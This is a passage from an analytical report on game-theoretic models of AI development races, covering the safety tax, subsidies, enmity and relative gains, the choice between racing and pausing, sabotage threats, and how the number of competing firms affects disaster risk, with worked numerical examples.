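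θ is the safety tax, the extra cost of making an AI system safe compared with an equally capable unsafe one. When θ is high, better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. The tax can be low or even negative where customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars probably would.

In the main version, where any racer can cause a disaster, a racer's average payoff is

$$u = \sigma q - d\,(1-\sigma) - rX$$

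where σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, q is the racer's chance of winning, d is the racer's own disaster cost, r is the price of compute and X is all the compute the racer buys. Limited liability would enter as a ceiling on d. Because Jensen and colleagues set the prize at 1, both d and r are measured relative to it. Doubling the prize therefore has the same effect as halving the racer's disaster cost and the price of its compute.

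Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical racers, more expensive compute makes a race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, s is 3, and a price rise leads a racer to halve both uses of compute. If θ is 2, its chance of causing no disaster rises from 75% to 81%, because lower performance makes safety easier. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 72%, because the lost safety work matters more.

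Subsidies for a single racer are harder to get right. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, while a very large one makes it almost perfectly safe because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured racer can spend freely on safety. When the safety tax is moderately high, it is best to subsidise the more productive racer, but when the tax is very high, it is better to subsidise nobody. The result for large subsidies also requires that racers value performance only as a way to win. A racer that wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake would keep spending on performance.

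Helping the racer with more to lose can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find many cases in which it is better to subsidise the racer that would lose less in a disaster. Subsidising the careful racer pushes its reckless rival to cut more corners. A subsidy for the reckless racer takes some pressure off it, and the careful one still won't sacrifice much safety to keep up. They found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, not by proving theorems. Racers in the model also cannot enter or leave the race.

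The model has no second government. Jensen and colleagues say in their discussion that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals, but they do not calculate this. The earlier example illustrates why countries might do so. Suppose a rule against cutting safety would lower the home company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. The government would impose the rule if it valued the prize at $100 billion, but not if it valued the prize at $1 trillion. The same government may therefore regulate a race it sees as commercial but not one it sees as strategic.

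A domestic rule can increase the danger if a foreign rival keeps racing. Gan considers a leading country six months ahead of a follower. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a requirement to do research with older models lowers it to 68%. But the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the older-models rule. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous, and give the follower time to catch up. A rule that fixes the shares of compute for research and safety at 5% and 25% from the start spreads the delay out and lowers the combined risk to 41%.

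For these figures, Gan assumes the danger ends as soon as one country finishes. If the other country carries on, the combined risk is 99% without any rule and still 86% under the fixed shares. In the model, the follower also never reacts to what the leader does, and Gan does not solve for the choices of companies and governments together.

A joint solution would have to let companies influence the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) notes that companies may move to escape burdensome regulation, and that competition between regulatory blocs still needs to be modelled. Companies can also cite the foreign race when they argue against regulation at home. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, industry submissions to governments repeatedly express the belief that safety oversight slows development too much for a country to stay competitive. A government that accepts this will see each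 rule as a greater disadvantage, whether or not the rule would have made its companies lose the race.

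## Setting the cost of losing

How strictly a government regulates a race may depend on how bad it thinks losing would be. The basic model represents this as enmity, which is the loss from a rival's safe win as a fraction of the loss from a disaster.

### What the loser is left with

For a company, losing means a smaller market share and a lower company value. Suppose a company would be worth $500 billion if it won, $300 billion if it came second, and nothing after a disaster that led governments to ban its products. Compared with winning, coming second costs it $200 billion and a disaster costs it $500 billion, so its enmity is 200/500, or 0.4. Now suppose that $250 billion of its value in every case comes from an older business that would survive the ban. A disaster then costs it only $250 billion, so its enmity doubles to 0.8, even though a rival's victory still costs it $200 billion.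 The term "enmity" is therefore slightly misleading, because a racer's enmity can be high even if it doesn't dislike anyone.

Limited liability caps a company's enmity at 1, as long as the company cares only about its own value and a disaster would make its shares worthless. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so coming second can't be worse for them than a disaster.

For a government, losing means less security and less influence over other countries, and these losses have no such ceiling. A government might prefer an accident from which its country would recover to permanent domination by a rival. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects statements by American politicians that suggest high enmity. Vice President Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control, and Defense Secretary Hegseth said that "the risks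 of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is the sort of evidence a modeller has, though it doesn't prove what a government would do if it had to choose.

### The dispute over relative gains

A company that comes second usually minds the money it misses out on. A government may also mind that its rival has gained. International relations scholars have argued since the 1980s about how much this matters. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states want absolute gains and concluded that international institutions could often help them cooperate. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied for the realists that states are "defensive positionalists", which don't necessarily want to get ahead of others but fear that others will get ahead of them. He drew on Kenneth Waltz's argument that if two states divide a gain two to one, the state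 with more may use its larger share to damage or destroy the other. This fear can arise even if neither state has bad intentions now, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions later.

Grieco turned this into a formula in which a deal's value to a state is the state's own payoff minus a sensitivity coefficient times the gap between its partner's payoff and its own. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tests the formula on a deal that gives a state 25 and its partner 60. With a coefficient of 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is above zero, so the state should accept. Yet Grieco had written that states refuse deals from which their partners gain more, so his formula allows some deals that his rule excludes.

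Lieshout also objects that Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state that expects an enemy to destroy it if it stands alone will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Similarly, a government that would gain less than its rival from an AI agreement still has to compare the agreement with a race that might kill its citizens.

Race models usually express relative payoffs by subtracting a weight k times the rival's gain, while Grieco's formula subtracts a coefficient times the gap between the two sides' gains. The two are equivalent after rescaling. A coefficient of g in Grieco's formula corresponds to a weight of g/(1 + g), so 0.7 becomes about 0.41 and 1 becomes 0.5. The weight never reaches 1, so a state in Grieco's formula always puts some value on its own gain.

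Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, thought the two camps were wrong to trace their disagreement to what states want, and linked a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares states to companies. Economists assume that a company maximises profit both in a competitive market and as a monopoly, although it behaves differently in each. Similarly, a state's concern for relative gains needs explaining, and it depends on conditions such as how easy it is to attack. A modeller should therefore change k when those conditions change, for example when weapons or defences improve, because a fixed k leaves out the cause of the concern.

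Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains make it harder for two states to cooperate, since anything one gains puts the other further behind. But he argued that the effect weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses a good deal may fall behind everyone who accepts it. He allowed that relative gains could still matter where a few states are much more important than the rest, which is how many people see the United States and China in AI.

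The argument continued in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and Snidal answered with a new proof that did not need them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, challenged two other assumptions. He argued that states compare gains in percentages and that new states now come from the break-up of old ones, as when the Soviet Union dissolved. He found that, under these assumptions, concern for relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation as the number of states rises.

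### Turning relative gains into enmity

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no k, but the definition of enmity makes it easy to derive the connection. Let the winner of a safe race gain 1 and the loser gain b, and let a disaster leave both with 0. If each of two racers subtracts k times its rival's gain, winning is worth 1 − kb, losing is worth b − k and a disaster is worth 0. Enmity is then

$$e = \frac{(1-kb)-(b-k)}{1-kb} = \frac{(1-b)(1+k)}{1-kb}$$

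The table gives the enmity for several values of b and k. The percentage after each one is the chance of disaster from the basic model's formula for two racers with μ = 1 and no information.

| Weight on the rival's gain (k) | Loser gets 0 | Loser gets 0.5 | Loser gets 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (50%) | 0.5 (0%) | 0.2 (0%) |
| 0.25 | 1.25 (60%) | 0.71 (30%) | 0.31 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 (67%) | 1 (50%) | 0.5 (0%) |
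| 1 | 2 (75%) | 2 (75%) | 2 (75%) |

When two racers compete and the loser gets half as much as the winner, both are fully safe if neither cares about the other's gain. If each subtracts half of the other's gain from its own, the chance of a disaster rises to 50%, even though the technology and the prize are the same.

Enmity exceeds 1 when k is greater than b, which means a racer would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues exclude such cases, but their reasoning for the no-information case still works for the values in the table. If everyone's capability is public, enmity above 1 adds no danger, because the runner-up has already given up all its safety at an enmity of 1.

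The bottom row describes racers that care only about the difference between them. A disaster that hits both equally leaves that difference at zero, so neither counts it as a loss. Two evenly matched racers each expect a payoff of zero whether the race is safe or deadly. Giving the loser a larger share doesn't help either, because the differences that remain matter just as much relative to one another.

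I don't think this row describes any real government. Realists say that states care about relative position because they want to survive, so it would be strange for a state to treat its own destruction as a draw. Even the middle of the table may exaggerate the danger, because it assumes the racers lose only the prize in a disaster. Suppose b and k are both 0.5, and each racer also has something worth 1 today that a disaster would destroy. If each takes half as much comfort in its rival's loss as it suffers from its own, enmity falls from 1 to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. If it takes no comfort in its rival's loss, enmity is 0.43 and the chance of disaster is zero. Anyone who applies a relative weight therefore has to decide whether it covers shared losses as well as gains.

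The same method gives a rough test of Snidal's argument. Let each racer subtract k times the average gain of its rivals. With n racers, enmity becomes

$$e = \frac{(1-b)\left(1+\frac{k}{n-1}\right)}{1-kb}$$

With b and k at 0.5, enmity is 1 for two racers and 0.75 for five. Concern for relative gains adds 50 percentage points to the chance of disaster with two racers but only 13 with five, which fits Snidal's claim. The five-racer race is still more dangerous overall, with a 73% chance of disaster, because extra competitors raise the danger even when nobody cares about relative gains.

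### Companies that cannot afford to come second

A company that cares only about its own profit can have as much enmity as a state, although people often assume that only states care about relative position. In a winner-take-all market, the loser gets nothing, so such a company has an enmity of 1 (the top left cell of the table). A government that would get half the prize and puts a weight of 0.5 on its rival's gain also has an enmity of 1, so the basic model predicts the same behaviour from both.

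One way to tell them apart would be to ask whether a racer would pay $1 billion just to cost its rival $3 billion. A racer with k above one third would pay. A company with absolute payoffs would refuse, unless it expected the damage to increase its own profits later. They also differ in how much the loser has to receive before both racers are fully safe, which in the two-racer example is half the winner's gain for the company and 80% of it for the government.

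Scholars also disagree about whether states always care about relative gains. Grieco notes that Robert Keohane expected this concern to hold back cooperation only when states compete for things like status, and Charles Lipson only in security matters. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. If Keohane and Lipson are right, a government might give almost no weight to a rival's income from chatbots but a lot to its military AI. Since the same AI system can serve both purposes, k would depend on which use the government had in mind.

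### If the race has no finish line

Arbel and Tokson reject the assumption behind all these calculations that somebody wins. They argue that AI competition has no clear end, unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing, and that a lead doesn't last because knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept quiet about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies did this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

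Arbel and Tokson also doubt that an early lead brings lasting profits. Customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, and unlike a social network, a model doesn't gain much from having more users. They admit that both sides have strong arguments, and that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have stayed with their leaders for decades. They attribute this to factories, capital and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

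In the basic model, leaks bring b closer to 1. If the winner takes all the profits for four months before its rival catches up, and they share the profits equally for the rest of a five-year period, the winner gets 32 months' worth and the loser gets 28. With absolute payoffs, enmity is only 0.13, so two racers with μ = 1 and no information would both be fully safe.

The main reply is that AI may start to improve itself, so that a short lead grows instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson answer that this would require exponential growth, while research usually has diminishing returns and would run into limits on hardware and electricity. A rival would also begin to catch up once its own systems could improve themselves. I find this persuasive for a lead used only to sell products, but less so for governments, since a temporary lead can have permanent effects if the leader uses it to disable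 its rival. Arbel and Tokson say that disabling a rival is the only lasting way to win a military AI race, and they object that it would amount to a war of domination. But a government can fear that its rival might start such a war even if it doesn't want one itself.

If there is a 50% chance that the winner uses its four months to shut the other side out for good, the winner expects 46 months' worth of the prize and the loser expects 14. Enmity rises to 0.70 and the chance of disaster to 28%. The objection therefore lowers the estimate of enmity more for companies that will go on competing for customers than for governments that expect force to be used.

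### Lowering enmity by contract

Companies could also lower their enmity deliberately. Under a windfall clause, each promises to donate a share τ of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this promise to the basic model. Their donation enmity, d, measures how much less a racer values donated money than money it keeps. If d is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to the racer, whoever donates it. The companies then behave as if their enmity were

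$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-d\tau}$$

Enmity falls because both companies value the donation equally, so they compete only for the money the winner keeps. For two companies with an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster without a clause is 50% and each company's average payoff is 0.25. If d is 0.2 and both promise five ninths of the prize, enmity falls to 0.5, both companies are fully safe, and each one's average payoff rises to 0.67. Even promising to donate everything would leave them better off than having no clause, if a donated dollar were worth more than 25 cents to them.

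More generally, Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from a wider range of clauses when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs it, so that no company gives up profits while its rivals keep theirs.

A clause can also help after one company has pulled ahead. Suppose everyone knows each company's capabilities, and the leader's best safety level without a clause is 0.4. With d at 0.3, a pledge of about 68% would lead it to choose full safety and raise its average payoff from 0.4 to 0.8. But a leader so far ahead that it already chooses full safety would only lose money by signing.

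Bova and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that companies would rarely want to leave a clause once they learned their position in the race, and that early promises are therefore credible. This seems right until a company wins. The winner then already has its safe AI and would be better off keeping the money, so someone has to make it pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

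### What states could do instead

Governments would struggle to enforce an agreement to share the gains, because no court could make a victorious state hand them over. One answer is to pay before anyone knows who will win. States have often compensated partners that worried about getting the worse part of a deal. Grieco mentions special subsidies that drew Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, and Sweden's offer to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would help Norwegian industry. These payments were between friendly countries for economic projects. Rivals would have to settle much larger and vaguer claims, and the 80% figure suggests they would also need to share more.

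Armstrong and colleagues propose building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. In their model, sharing technology may not make the race safer. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a transfer that halves both leaves the safety level unchanged. A joint project avoids this problem because the partners no longer race each other, though they still have to agree on who controls the result.

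Powell's argument suggests another approach, which is to limit what a winner could do with its lead. If the loser can still defend itself, its rival's gain is less threatening, so b rises and k falls without any promise from the winner. Nuclear weapons may already provide some of this protection. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disable with cyberattacks, so even very advanced AI might not remove China's ability to retaliate. They also warn that a state that expected to lose this ability might attack first.

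However, more weapons do not reliably make losing tolerable. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that are uncertain whether others want their territory. Arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable to the state that arms, which creates a feedback loop. In a race model, this loop would lower b, so a government that armed to protect itself from the consequences of losing could end up increasing enmity.

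## Checking whether rival states face a prisoner's dilemma

A government that fears losing still has to work out whether racing is its best response. Most models of this decision give two governments the same two options, to race or to pause. Which game they are playing depends on whether each government prefers racing alone to both pausing, and whether it prefers both racing to pausing alone.

### The case for racing

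Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate every other country); a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or probably will. On these assumptions, racing is the dominant strategy. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes a blunter version of the argument, in which the winner takes all and "there is no pause button".

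Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply by taking the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report and changing one payoff at a time:

| | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing together is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings its own gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

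The first change leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. The second reflects the chance that a rival slightly behind could defend itself, steal the leader's model or attack its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this change stops racing from being dominant. But racing is still never worse than pausing, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will pause would race. Only the third change produces a stag hunt.

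They could have reached that result without it. They subtract the danger of racing from the payoff for racing together but not from the payoff for racing alone, although a lone racer can also lose control of its AI. If they subtracted 1 from both, the payoff for racing alone would be 2, already less than the 3 for pausing together.

They don't say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They think no government could be that certain, and warn that a state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to do the same.

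### When the prize is also the danger

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the belief driving the race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also makes racing self-defeating. An advantage that large would give a rival a reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that powerful might also escape control, or give the few people in charge of it too much power at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore rank pausing together far above racing alone, though they say their analysis would hold even if the preference were mild.

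If a state only mildly preferred pausing together to racing while its rival paused, the game could still be a stag hunt, but the state would need to trust its rival much more before pausing. If the payoff for pausing together in Katzke and Futerman's illustration were 3 instead of 10, the confidence a state needs that its rival will pause would rise from one in nine to one half.

Researchers also disagree about how dangerous it is to race alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. If so, a lone racer might run less risk than two racers, and the game could be a prisoner's dilemma after all. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that this plan assumes that China would not attack first and that the United States would use its lead for safety. They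 add that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment, the work of getting AI to do what its designers intend.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman propose verification as the answer to mistrust. They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That looks doubtful while the companies building the most capable systems also sell them to the public.

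### How dangerous must racing look?

Roussel and colleagues keep the basic model's three outcomes but let a disaster be much worse than losing. A safe win is still worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. Enmity in this model is W/(1 + C), so a very severe disaster has the same effect as low enmity in the basic model.

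These outcomes are enough to build a payoff table. In a winner-take-all race with C = 3, multiplying all payoffs by 100 makes a win worth 100, a loss 0 and a disaster −300. This example assumes that a state racing against a pausing rival wins 80% of the time, and that each state wins half the time if both race or both pause. A racing winner loses control with probability q, while a pausing winner never does. The payoff for racing alone is then 0.8 × [100(1 − q) − 300q], or 80 − 320q. Racing together gives each state 50 − 350q, and pausing alone gives 20 − 240q.

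| Believed chance of losing control (q) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 64 | 32.5 | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 50 | 32 | −2.5 | −16 | Stag hunt |
| 30% | 50 | −16 | −55 | −52 | Pausing is dominant |

The switches come at about 9% and 27%. Just above the first switch, at a q of 10%, a government should pause only if it is at least 90% confident that its rival will pause too. The required confidence falls to 43% at a q of 15% and to 19% at a q of 20%.

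Roussel and colleagues hold the risk of racing at 15% and ask how large C has to be. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)P_{\text{lose}} - 1$$

and the better reply to a rival that races if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)P_{\text{lose}} - 1$$

Here s is a racing state's safety level (0.85), and P_lose is a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. B is the boost from racing and equals (1 − s)/σ, where a larger σ makes the result depend more on luck.

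For two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the choice to race or pause depends on how far losing control is below a total defeat, divided by how far a win is above it. If this ratio is below 1.59, both states race. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does. A moratorium can therefore serve each state's own interest once the ratio reaches about 1.6, but a state would need to think the ratio was almost nine before pausing while its rival raced.

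The conditions are easier to meet if winning matters less. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the first threshold to 0.81. Raising σ to 0.2 reduces it to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so σ measures luck in the race. Their model therefore doesn't describe a government that doubts anyone can win.

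Unequal states find a joint pause harder to reach. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it pauses once C passes 1.35, whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing against a pausing leader until C reaches 3.56, because racing is its only good chance of winning. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

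Cooperation is also possible in other models from the research organisation RAND. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

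### The suicide region

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* seems to contradict all this, because a worse disaster does nothing to slow the race. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets L and the other gets F:

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, S is the follower's share of the value, D is each state's loss from a disaster, and I is the cost of deploying. Suppose V is 50, π is 0.8, S is 0, D is 400 and I is 10.

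1. Deploying first brings 40 in expected value, 80 in expected damage and a cost of 10, for a total of −50. If nobody deployed, both states would get 0.
2. Letting the rival deploy first brings no value and the same 80 in expected damage, for a total of −80.
3. A state that expects its rival to deploy therefore does so first, because −50 is better than −80.
4. The expected damage is the same either way, so it cancels out of the comparison. The state prefers to go first whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], which is 12.5.
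5. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which is 112.5.

Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 112.5 the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose from doing so. Doubling D raises the upper end to 212.5 but does not change the lower end.

The result depends mostly on the third step. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, whereas Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins. Suppose both states can still wait, and chance decides who goes first if both try to deploy. A state then gets 0 if both wait, −50 if it alone deploys, −65 if both try to deploy and −80 if it alone waits. This is a stag hunt, in which a state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 23% likely to wait. If D doubles, that threshold falls to 10%. A worse disaster therefore widens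 the suicide region, but it also reduces the trust that the two states need to avoid it.

Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. Sharing the value would eliminate the region in this example if the follower got about 47%. Tan also suggests that a regulator hold collateral, which a developer would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. That could work for a company, but the players in the model are sovereign states with no regulator above them.

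### Adding sabotage to the payoffs

A state that pauses could use force against a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called mutually assured AI malfunction. Under it, states would derail any project aimed at superintelligence through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes.

The payoff table with a 5% chance of losing control gave a prisoner's dilemma, but sabotage can change that. Suppose sabotage stops a lone racer half the time. When it succeeds, both states are level again at 50 each, but the racer also suffers damage worth 20. The expected payoff for racing alone falls from 64 to 47, and the expected payoff for pausing alone rises from 8 to 29. The game becomes a stag hunt, even though neither state thinks AI is more dangerous than before.

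This works only if the pausing state would actually attack. If the attack might start a war in which each state loses 300, attacking is better than giving in only if the chance of war is below about 6%. With a 15% chance of losing control, the limit rises to about 10%, because giving in is then worse. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. They allow that either might risk war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

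Even a credible threat may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving, so projects would eventually stop needing the large data centres that make good targets. Better security could also rule out quiet sabotage and leave missiles as the only threat. A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden system there.

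Models of companies can usually leave out sabotage because it is illegal, and a company under attack could go to the police instead of retaliating. A threat of sabotage is therefore weak even if the attack would succeed. Leaving sabotage out is harder to justify when the companies are in rival countries, since a foreign government could attack them.

### When the two governments disagree about the risk

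Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs to future work. Their payoff table, without sabotage, can be used to test what happens when beliefs differ. Suppose government A puts the chance of losing control at 15% and government B puts it at 5%. B races whatever A does. Knowing this, A races too, because its payoff is −2.5 if it races and −16 if it pauses. If A's estimate were 30%, it would pause but B would still race, so the less worried government decides whether there is a race.

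The two states' estimates of the risk don't have to match, though. If A puts it at 15% and B at 12%, both are in a stag hunt, and they can pause together if A is at least 43% confident that B will pause and B is at least two thirds confident that A will. Each also has to know roughly what the other believes. Suppose both put the risk at 15%, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other puts it at 5% and so will race. Neither can then be more than 40% confident that the other will pause, which is below the 43% each needs, so both race.

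The states also have to agree on how bad losing control would be. If B sets C at 1 instead of 3, racing is its dominant strategy even at a 15% risk. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are good evidence that concern has spread, but weak evidence of what either government would accept to win. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which presents the same model to general readers, says that whether the conditions for a moratorium now hold is "a separate question".

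A government may also trust its own safety work more than its rival's. In Tan's model, this increases the advantage of going first by D times the difference between the two estimates of π. If each state in the earlier example thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the confidence it needs before waiting rises from 23% to 41%.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs, for example by leading governments to share the gains. In the payoff table, an accident that raised both governments' estimates from 5% to 15% would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If it raised only one government's estimate, both would still race. If each government blamed the accident on its rival's poor safety work, both would have more reason to deploy first in Tan's model.

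## Setting the number of rivals

Models of rival governments usually have two players, but anyone modelling companies has to choose how many to include. In the basic model, adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely, but in other models it makes one less likely.

### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. They find that dividing an industry among more firms makes a disaster more likely, even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because the firms together spend a larger share on speed.

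They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect a loss but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

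A small example, which is not the paper's own model, reproduces this pattern. Each of n firms has resources R and spends a share σ of them on speed. Its speed, x = σR, is the rate at which it reaches AGI. If it wins, the chance of disaster p equals the share it spent on speed. A safe winner gains V, safe losers get nothing, and a disaster costs every firm D. With a discount rate of r, a firm's average payoff is

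$$u_i=\frac{x_i\,[V-p_i(V+D)]-D\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\,p_j}{r+\sum_j x_j}$$

At an equilibrium in which all firms choose the same share,

$$r\,[V-2\sigma(V+D)]+\sigma R\,[(n-1)V-\sigma((2n-1)V+nD)]=0$$

Let V and D both be 100 and the discount rate 5% a year. If the whole industry spent all its resources on speed, AGI would take 20 months on average. The firms share these resources equally.

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster | Each firm's average gain when someone reaches AGI | Chance of disaster with ten times the resources |
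|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 73 | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 17 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 28% | −16 | 29% |
| 12 | 30% | −24 | 31% |

The critical number of firms in this example is 2 + V/D, which equals three. With six firms, each loses 12 on average from racing, after discounting. A firm that left would lose 21 if the other five carried on as before, so no firm leaves.

### Why extra resources can help or hurt

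The last column of the table follows the same pattern as the paper's result on resources. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the chance of disaster when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above.

In the example, this happens because speed makes a firm more likely to beat its rivals and also brings AGI forward, whoever wins. With one or two firms, AGI is good for each of them on average, so impatience gives them another reason to hurry. If they all have more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so impatience matters less and the firms shift towards safety.

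With six firms, AGI is bad for each of them on average, so each holds back slightly to postpone it. Extra resources weaken this incentive and shift the firms towards speed, because one firm's restraint delays AGI less when its rivals are faster. With three firms, neither the date of AGI nor extra resources affect their average payoff.

Only the ratio of resources to the discount rate matters in the equation, so greater impatience has the same effect as a smaller budget. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Growiec and Prettner's finding that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and then invest less in reducing it. Between two firms, this could create a feedback loop in which danger makes them more impatient and therefore less careful, which increases the danger.

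Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. The example supports this order, because ten times the resources makes two firms safer but six firms slightly more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to move more slowly, because its competitors slow down too. Suppose one of the two firms in the example commits to spending 17% of its resources on speed instead of 22%. The other's best reply falls to 21%. The first firm's average payoff rises from 12.4 to 12.7, but its rival's rises to 17.0, so each firm would prefer the other to make the commitment. A rule that binds both firms would avoid this problem, which fits Bueno de Mesquita's remark that companies may support regulation out of self-interest.

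The paper also considers adding a cautious public project to the race. UChicago Harris reports that this extra competitor could improve outcomes by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care. A public project that raced at full speed would lose this advantage.

### When two is the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reached the opposite conclusion about extra competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but loosening them beyond some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. Every player's technology goes into use, so the danger depends on whichever player sets the loosest restrictions.

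A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals therefore becomes weaker without making anyone safer. All players end up with the same restrictions, and the player that most wants to win determines how tight these can be. An equilibrium in which nobody imposes any restrictions also always exists, and it is the only equilibrium if winning depends strongly enough on power.

Let a catastrophe cost each player 1 and let winning be worth π to the most eager player. With n players, decisiveness m and a risk that rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula for the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

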